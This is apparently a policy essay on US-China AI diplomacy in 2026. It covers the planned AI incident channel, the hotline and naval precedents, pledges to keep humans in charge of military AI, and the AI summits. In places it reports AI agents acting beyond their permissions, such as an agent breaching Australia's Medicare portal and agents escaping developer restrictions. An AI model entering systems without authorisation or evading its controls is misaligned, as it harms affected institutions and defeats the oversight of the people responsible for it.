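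Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents reached no formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own list of results. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its AI passage. AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

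| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Change of name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

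The American and Chinese texts are almost identical in substance but use different names for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the difference comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and proposed "super intelligence" instead. According to the American text, both leaders adopted his term, but the Chinese government still used "AI" the next day.

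Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. An official who took "SI incident" in that sense would have almost nothing to report, even though an ordinary AI agent can shut down a hospital's computers. This misunderstanding is unlikely for now because Bessent uses SI for AI in general. But neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody could tell which events would call for a message or what the message would contain.

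Neither government gave up anything it was building. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the summit mainly for its working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating. The Chinese text also promises a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries "as soon as possible". An AI agent's intrusion into a military network could fall under both arrangements, so officials would need to know in advance which channel to use.

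### November 2026

The negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account, which had spoken to people involved on the Chinese side, expected the November talks to cover three subjects. The governments would work out what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. They would also place AI in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

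Bessent set out American expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He wanted to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems", and he warned against illusions about their differences. Etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable.

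Both lists include incident warnings. Bessent's interest in testing could also fit with China's interest in grading risks, since governments that test for different dangers will grade the same model differently. The lists differ more on enforcement and on who takes part. Yuyuan Tantian wanted consequences for failing to report, which Bessent did not mention, and a role for other countries, which Trump has little interest in. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

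Trump and Xi met later that day. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

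This can be consistent with what he told APEC, because an arrangement between two leading powers is not global regulation. But he also said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted there, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That aim fits both remarks, and it allows for warnings and testing but very little restraint.

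It is not clear whether the November exchange took place. On 21 November the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. UDN named He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the two sides and said that officials were preparing the meeting within their trade consultations. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have counted as the exchange, because on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month.

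The two governments appear to have agreed on the channel but not yet set it up. Bessent spoke on 10 November of "establishing" it, and a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

Putting He and Bessent in charge solves the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva, since both are senior economic officials with direct access to their presidents. It also ties AI to trade. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI safety would also be the ones fighting over tariffs.

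### How an incident channel could work

The two governments have not published a procedure, but the experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe several of the necessary parts. Put together, and with some gaps filled in, they might work like this:

1. A company discovers that its model or agent has done something serious and reports it to its own government. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to do this.
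2. Government specialists compare the event with a threshold that both countries have agreed on.
3. If it crosses the threshold, a dedicated technical office sends a notice to its counterpart. Triolo suggests placing these offices in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two leaders.
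4. The first notice contains what the other side needs to protect itself: when the event began, which systems it affects, whether it is still going on, how to recognise the agent's activity, and whether anyone intended it.
5. The receiving office confirms that it has the message, compares it with records from its own networks and asks questions. A fuller account follows once the sender knows more.

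The threshold in the second step is hard to set. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, the offices might exchange so many notices that they miss an important one. Chan's is easier to manage, but it could exclude an intrusion that looked like espionage and did no damage. A sensible compromise would be to report any intrusion into government systems or critical infrastructure, and other events only if they cause serious harm.

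A government can check some of the notices it receives much better than others. If an American AI agent enters a Chinese network, the Chinese operator can check the notice against its own logs. If a model escapes its restrictions inside an American company and never touches a Chinese system, China has no independent record. It could ask for an outside investigator's findings, but it would mostly have to trust the American account.

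A government would also have to judge whether an event described as an accident really was one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents reached sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, it was unclear how the other could show that no deliberate attack was under way.

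A notice could help China tell an accident from an attack. Suppose that China detects an intrusion from the United States and initially puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent. Suppose also that the United States would send a notice after 80 percent of accidents, and a false one after 20 percent of attacks to disguise them. A notice would then lower the chance of an attack to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20 percent. If no notice arrived, the chance would rise to 80 percent.

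If American companies report so poorly that Washington sends notices after only 30 percent of accidents, a notice lowers the chance of an attack only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40 percent, and silence raises it to about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows that a channel is only as informative as the domestic reporting behind it. It also shows that silence looks more suspicious when a channel has a good reputation, so one unreported accident could frighten the other side more than if the channel had never existed.

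### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

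A better telephone line would not have shortened the three-month delay, because Australia and the United States are close allies whose officials can already reach each other at any hour. The delay came earlier, at OpenAI. If the company did not notice for most of that time, its monitoring failed. If it noticed in June and kept quiet, a duty to report was missing. In either case, an American office for AI incidents would have had nothing to send until the company told it.

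The breach would probably have fallen short of Chan's threshold of serious harm, since its direct effects were minor. It would have met Triolo's threshold, because the agent entered a system without permission. Few governments would accept a foreign company's software entering their health records without a warning, even if it did little damage there.

Australian officials could have checked a notice fairly easily by comparing the times and addresses in it with the portal's records. They could then have closed the gap and looked for traces of the same agent elsewhere.

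The same delay would have been far more dangerous if the target had been a Chinese health portal. Chinese security officials might have found the intrusion in July and traced it to American servers. If they had asked Washington about it, Washington could have truthfully answered that it knew of no such operation, but the answer would have sounded like a lie. The company's disclosure in September would then have shown that the intrusion did come from an American system, and Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the next denial.

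The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings. A government that finds a strange intrusion should be able to ask whether an AI agent is behind it, and the other government needs a way to get an answer from its companies within hours. This would help even when the company has missed the incident, because the victim may notice it first.

### The hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea

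During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to send, decode and translate. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct communications link. The link was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not the red telephone of popular imagination. The two sides communicated in writing, each in its own language, to give translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages around the clock to find faults before anyone needed the line.

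The hotline was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. An AI notice would likewise be meant to explain an alarming event before the other side reaches its own conclusion.

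The hotline lasted because it was cheap, was equally useful to both sides and did not depend on how well their leaders got on. The two sides did not have to agree on what had caused a crisis to use it. But it could not make the other side answer, a problem the United States has since had with China. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and he declined.

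Soviet and American warships used to follow each other closely, cross in front of each other and aim their guns at each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions, and it banned them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's vessels. Each government had to announce dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead. Naval attachés would exchange information about collisions, and the two sides would review the agreement every year.

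This agreement put no limit on the number of ships, their weapons or where on the high seas they could sail. It outlasted the détente that produced it largely because the navies ran it without publicity and because every captain gained from it. A captain could see at once whether the other ship was obeying the rules, and could respond or save the complaint for the annual meeting. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988 two Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

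AI incidents are harder to manage by agreement than incidents involving missiles and ships, which the governments owned. Private companies run most of the AI systems that might cause an incident. An AI agent can also work through rented servers in a third country, which makes it harder to trace to a state than a warship flying a flag. Both governments may fail to notice an agent for months, whereas the crews of two ships know immediately that they have collided. Washington and Beijing also have not yet agreed on what an AI incident is, while the American and Soviet navies already knew in 1972 what a dangerous manoeuvre looked like.

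Even so, the naval agreement is probably the better model. The hotline served leaders in a crisis, but most AI incidents will be too small to involve a president and too technical for diplomats to handle. Specialists who meet every year to review the previous year's cases and adjust the rules could learn from minor accidents before a major one happens. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without notices, the two countries cannot build up the record of cases they need to learn how the risks are changing.

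### Arguments for and against the talks

The first argument for the talks is that they are easy to hold. They require some officials, a few meetings and a technical office in each country, and neither side has to delay a model. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that an exchange about risks is the "low-hanging fruit". Critics can reply that the talks are easy to hold because they achieve little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate. But he also sees value in dialogue as a way to build confidence, and in a stag hunt a modest rise in confidence can change what a government does.

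Both sides would also gain from the channel whatever they think of each other. Even a Chinese government that plans to win the race doesn't want a war over an American company's runaway agent. But the benefit depends on domestic work that neither summit covered. The United States might be slow to introduce a duty to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government may move slowly and that California could go first. A state law could help, since many of the leading developers are based there, but California would still need a way to pass reports quickly to whoever runs the channel in Washington.

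Supporters add that the two countries can keep safety talks separate from their rivalry, and there is some evidence for this. The United States tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, but Xi still met Trump three days later and discussed AI safety. The analysis from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns, however, that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies into line with their stated aims. The summit was also an easy test, because both leaders wanted it to go well. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test, because China might then suspend the channel, as it suspended other talks in 2022. The governments could reduce that risk by agreeing now that their technical offices will stay in contact even when ministers stop meeting.

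Much of the present goodwill depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while they were both running things, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This is a serious weakness, because Trump has about two years left in office and the Geneva talks did not survive the last change of president. Kelly and colleagues argue for talking regularly before the first crisis, and habits among specialists can outlast the leaders who started them, as they did between the navies. The two governments have until January 2029 to set up an office that doesn't depend on this friendship, with staff, a budget and a record of answering the other side.

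Warnings can also expose weaknesses. A rival that is warned that an agent has escaped its restrictions learns that the developer's controls failed. If the warning includes how the agent escaped, the rival also learns a method of attack or a new capability. A company that expects its report to end up in Beijing therefore has a reason to write as little as possible. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. The best protection is to send only what the recipient needs. A hospital under attack needs to know which connections to block and which files to look for, not how the developer trained the agent. This works less well when the defence reveals the weakness, for instance when the only remedy is to repair an undisclosed flaw that the sender's own intelligence services are using. A government will then be tempted to stay silent, and the channel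 cannot prevent this.

The most basic objection is that nothing agreed so far limits what either country builds. Two governments could warn each other of every accident and still race until one was too big to contain. Frequent, reassuring messages might even make racing feel safer than it is. The Incidents at Sea agreement only partly answers this objection, because it made a naval rivalry less dangerous without slowing it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls for the dialogue to go further and examine how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the November talks, considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

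The closest Trump and Xi have come to a limit is on the use of AI, not its development. Bessent said after Shenzhen that they had agreed on human involvement in major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

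## Pledges to keep humans in charge of weapons

The Shenzhen agreement that Bessent described was the second of its kind. In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that a person, not an AI system, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements ruled out only certain uses of military AI and left the two countries free to build any kind they liked.

### The wording in Lima and Shenzhen

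After the Lima meeting, The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reported that both leaders saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same phrase. Both documents add that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Beijing's formal statement, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear phrase but not the statement about military AI, so the nuclear phrase was probably the one the negotiators cared about.

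Nobody has published a text of the Shenzhen agreement. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, so its wording comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Where the wording comes from | Written statements by both governments | Bessent's television interview |
| Decisions it covers | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "any military decisions that SI makes", or only "major military actions" |
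| Role of the human | Has "control" | Is "involved" |
| Chinese version | The same phrase | AI in general should stay under human control |

The Straits Times quotes Bessent giving three versions of the agreement: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover even a single shot. The last applies only to the start of a large operation, which no army begins without a general's order anyway, and software could pick every target after that.

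"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who receives a notice and may object to it is involved, but control requires the power to refuse and enough time and information to use that power sensibly.

The Chinese account doesn't settle which version is right. Global Times reported Xi's call for AI to stay under human control but mentioned no agreement on military decisions. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September about the development of AI as a whole. His sentence in Shenzhen is therefore consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. No public document sets out exactly what Xi promised. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the talks.

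The agreement is still encouraging in one respect, because Trump's own Treasury Secretary presented a similar limit in 2026 as one of the main achievements of the president's trip to Asia. When a reporter in Lima asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in 2024 whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the nuclear pledge, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not" (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Little further cooperation followed for the next year and a half, TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (May 2026).

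### A launch, a drone and a list of targets

Suppose satellites detect what may be incoming nuclear missiles. An AI system combines their data with radar, puts the chance of an attack at 97 percent and recommends a response. The president has ten minutes to decide and approves it. The country has kept the Lima pledge because a person made the decision, even though the president had no information except the system's output. Shenzhen adds little, because a nuclear strike is a major military action on any reading and the president was certainly involved.

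American policy at the time was stricter than the pledge. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the Biden administration had issued its own prohibition a month before Lima. It required a human in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision, and the word "informing" extends the rule to warning systems. In September 1983, one such system reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty. Petrov was a useful check because he had his own reason to doubt the system. He judged the report a false alarm partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

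A drone that chooses its own target is a harder case. Suppose a soldier sends one towards a column of vehicles, the enemy jams the radio link, and the drone selects a truck and destroys it. The Lima statement does not cover this case. Under Bessent's broadest version, whether the strike is allowed depends on whether launching the drone counts as being involved in the choice of truck. The narrower versions would not cover a strike on a single truck. A thousand such drones in one morning might well amount to a major operation, but neither government has explained how to count small strikes together.

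China may also mean something narrower by human control than an American reader would assume. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it described unacceptable weapons as those that, among other things, involve no human at any stage and that nobody can stop once they have started. A drone that its operator could recall would arguably fall outside that description.

Software can also rank targets for an officer to approve. In an invented example, it lists 200 targets, of which 20 are mistakes. An officer who spends ten minutes on each target might catch 15 of the mistakes, but needs more than 33 hours. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in 67 minutes and might catch two. A human approves every strike in both cases, but the army that checks less is far faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay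 with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. This seems to me the most important gap in both pledges, because an army can drift into cursory checks without anyone deciding to break a promise.

### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

Other governments have tried to write more detailed rules. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. The declaration does not ban any weapons, but its endorsers pledge to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of military AI, test systems throughout their working lives, train people not to trust them blindly, and be able to switch them off. An early draft included a pledge to keep human control over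 nuclear weapons, which was removed from the final version.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and each summit has produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

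The Seoul document used the broader wording from American policy, calling for human control over everything critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China declined to endorse the document in September 2024 but accepted the narrower Lima phrase two months later. When a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, he said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier. China may have objected to the broader wording, or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

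The A Coruña document has 20 points, including human oversight of weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). About a third of the 85 countries at the summit signed it at the time. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements later that month and thought it unclear whether there would be another summit. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which depends on drones to defend itself. It does not include Russia, India, Israel or, despite Al Olama's call for an agreement on autonomous weapons, the UAE.

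Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that several delegates blamed the poor turnout on tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries wary of joint agreements. Washington had endorsed similar principles twice, so the commitments can't have been its main obstacle to signing. Trump's dislike of international rules is a likelier explanation, and it would also explain why he was willing to agree on something with Xi alone.

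### Fourteen years of talks in Geneva

Unlike the summits, the Geneva talks could lead to binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

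In 2019 states agreed on principles under which humans remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. A review conference in 2021 only reaffirmed these principles and sent the subject back to experts. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text and Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

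The review conference of November 2026 went much the same way. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, and the final session ran past four in the morning on 21 November. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, complained that states had settled for a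 14th year of talks.

Two days after Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision, American diplomats helped block a process that might have made that idea law. The two positions are consistent only if the Shenzhen agreement is narrow or the United States never meant it to be binding.

Willing countries could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty, since the countries that most need cheap weapons often have a dangerous neighbour.

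### What the armed forces are building

On 30 September 2026, a week after Xi's visit to Washington, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command, led by a four-star officer, will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component.

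The command won't exist for about a year. Until then, Project Agincourt will prepare for it by bringing soldiers and entrepreneurs together and moving "decisions and dollars" closer to front-line units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth's model is Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. The main lesson he took from the war was the need for a system that can adapt quickly, rather than for any particular type of drone.

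None of this violates the Shenzhen agreement. A soldier can steer a drone by remote control, and a command that buys thousands of drones may keep a person in control of every strike. But an operator responsible for 50 drones cannot follow each one, and jamming gives an advantage to the side whose drones can finish an attack without an operator. Quick changes near the front make it harder for lawyers and senior officers to notice when a software update has removed a step that required human approval.

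China is under similar pressure. Liao told VOA that its armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. If each side expects the other's machines to act within seconds, a pause for human judgement begins to look like a weakness. This security dilemma can arise even if both governments sincerely want people in charge. Campaigners cited by CNA say that drones that strike independently are not yet widely used, although they believe that armies have used some in a few conflicts.

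### Why the words come easily and are hard to check

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants an accidental war, and leaders lose very little by promising to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because they want that power for themselves. In the earlier games, cheating scored 5 and mutual restraint scored 4, but for nuclear launch the gap is close to zero. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and he called the pledge a good place to start. Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

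The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leadership, which may want a response that doesn't depend on anyone surviving to order it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this, Perimeter, in the 1980s. China has more reason to worry than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads, against 1,770 deployed American ones, and would have more than 1,000 by 2030, many at higher readiness. Higher readiness leaves less time to think, but China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that only plans to retaliate can wait until it is sure.

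States gain much more from cheating on drones and targeting software, where speed wins battles, and they are unlikely to get caught. Satellites can count missile silos and ships, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to fire and one that doesn't may be the same aircraft with different software, and a technician could change one into the other overnight. Inspectors at an exercise might watch an officer approve every strike and learn nothing about the wartime settings, including whether an officer would have 20 seconds or ten minutes to decide. Nuclear procedures are even harder to inspect, because an enemy who understood them would know how to disrupt them. Technical verification methods may make cheating easier to detect, but neither pledge provides for any.

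### What a promise can do without inspectors

An unverifiable promise can still affect how armies behave. The people who write military manuals can cite a promise by the head of state. Engineers then build an approval step into the weapon and soldiers train with it, so removing it later takes time and a signed order. This may work particularly well in China, where officials take their wording from Xi. That reliance on wording also makes the difference between the two accounts of Shenzhen more serious, since "human control" is Xi's phrase and "major military actions" is Bessent's.

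The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is an encouraging but limited precedent. It banned the use of chemical weapons and provided for no inspections, yet the main armies in Europe didn't use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the treaty, and Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s despite having ratified it. Retaliation is a much weaker threat against an army that hands over its decisions to AI, because soldiers can tell when they have been gassed but not whether a person or a program chose them as a target.

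Domestic law could strengthen the American promise. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the US military adopts AI, according to Frudd (2026), but Congress has not passed them. A statute would outlast Trump's presidency, and Chinese officials could read it. But they would still have to trust American courts and commanders to apply it, and China has no independent legislature that could offer the same reassurance.

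The two militaries could also start with conduct that each can see. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reported that while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai for annual talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. They reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for safe encounters. The militaries could add rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, such as minimum distances and a way to reach the person responsible, without revealing their software. Captains could see a breach for themselves, as with the Incidents at Sea agreement.

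A pledge may be most useful for assigning blame. If an AI system sinks a ship, the system's owner will be tempted to call the loss a malfunction for which nobody is responsible. A government that has promised to keep people in charge has given up that excuse, and must either name the officer who made the decision or admit that there wasn't one. But this works only if others can quote the promise. Everyone can quote the Lima pledge, but China could answer a complaint about Shenzhen by saying that Xi never agreed to Bessent's version.

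## The AI summits and the United Nations

The declarations of the AI summits are public documents, unlike Xi's promise in Shenzhen. Three times as many countries signed the latest declaration as signed the first, but they promised less.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Countries that signed | United States and China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Both | Dangers of frontier models |
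| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | Only the United States | Risk thresholds and testing |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | Only China | Access, investment, jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Both | Spreading the benefits of AI |

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain limited the first summit to about 100 people from 30 countries chosen for their more advanced AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, their governments agreed that AI "poses significant risks", some from deliberate misuse and some from systems that don't do what people intended. The United States and China both signed it, two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to hold their own talks.

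Governments and companies were more specific in Seoul. Companies promised to write safety frameworks for their models, and ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the ministers also wanted national testing institutes to share methods and data. The ministers listed factors an assessment might consider, such as a model's capabilities, its resistance to attack and the ways people might misuse it. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu joined the companies' commitments.

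France changed the summits' focus in 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, and CSIS thought that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI rather than worry about its risks. The agreed text, reprinted in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists priorities that include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul but dropped the thresholds, and Transformer's *Leaked*, which was based on a draft, found that they built on none of the commitments made at those summits.

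The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that 58 countries, including China, backed the statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. According to VOV World (2025), Vice-President JD Vance wanted international rules that foster AI "rather than strangles it". DW reported that the British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

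The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country, and its focus moved further towards access to AI. An International Monetary Fund analysis cited by The National (2026) shows why access appeals to poorer governments. AI could affect up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and only 26 percent in low-income countries, but many poorer countries lack the chips, data and infrastructure to benefit from it. The summit's declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, so the United States could sign it without accepting any restriction.

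The United States and China have both signed only at the first and latest summits, neither of which produced specific commitments. Four summits are a small sample, though, and the American refusal to sign in Paris also had a lot to do with a new administration.

After the Paris summit, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reported a proposal from Oxford researchers to split the summits into one track on the dangers of frontier models and another on using AI in the public interest. A similar split has since developed without anyone planning it. The main series continues in Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028, with prosperity and access high on the agenda, while governments worried about frontier models have begun to write their own texts elsewhere.

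### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has wanted a role in overseeing AI from the start. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Bletchley summit that global oversight of AI should follow the principles of the UN Charter, according to Global Issues' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). In 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which proposed a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026), though neither deals with military AI.

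The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from different regions and disciplines. The panel assesses what researchers know about AI and where they disagree. It reports once a year, without telling governments what to do, and can also publish shorter briefs. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

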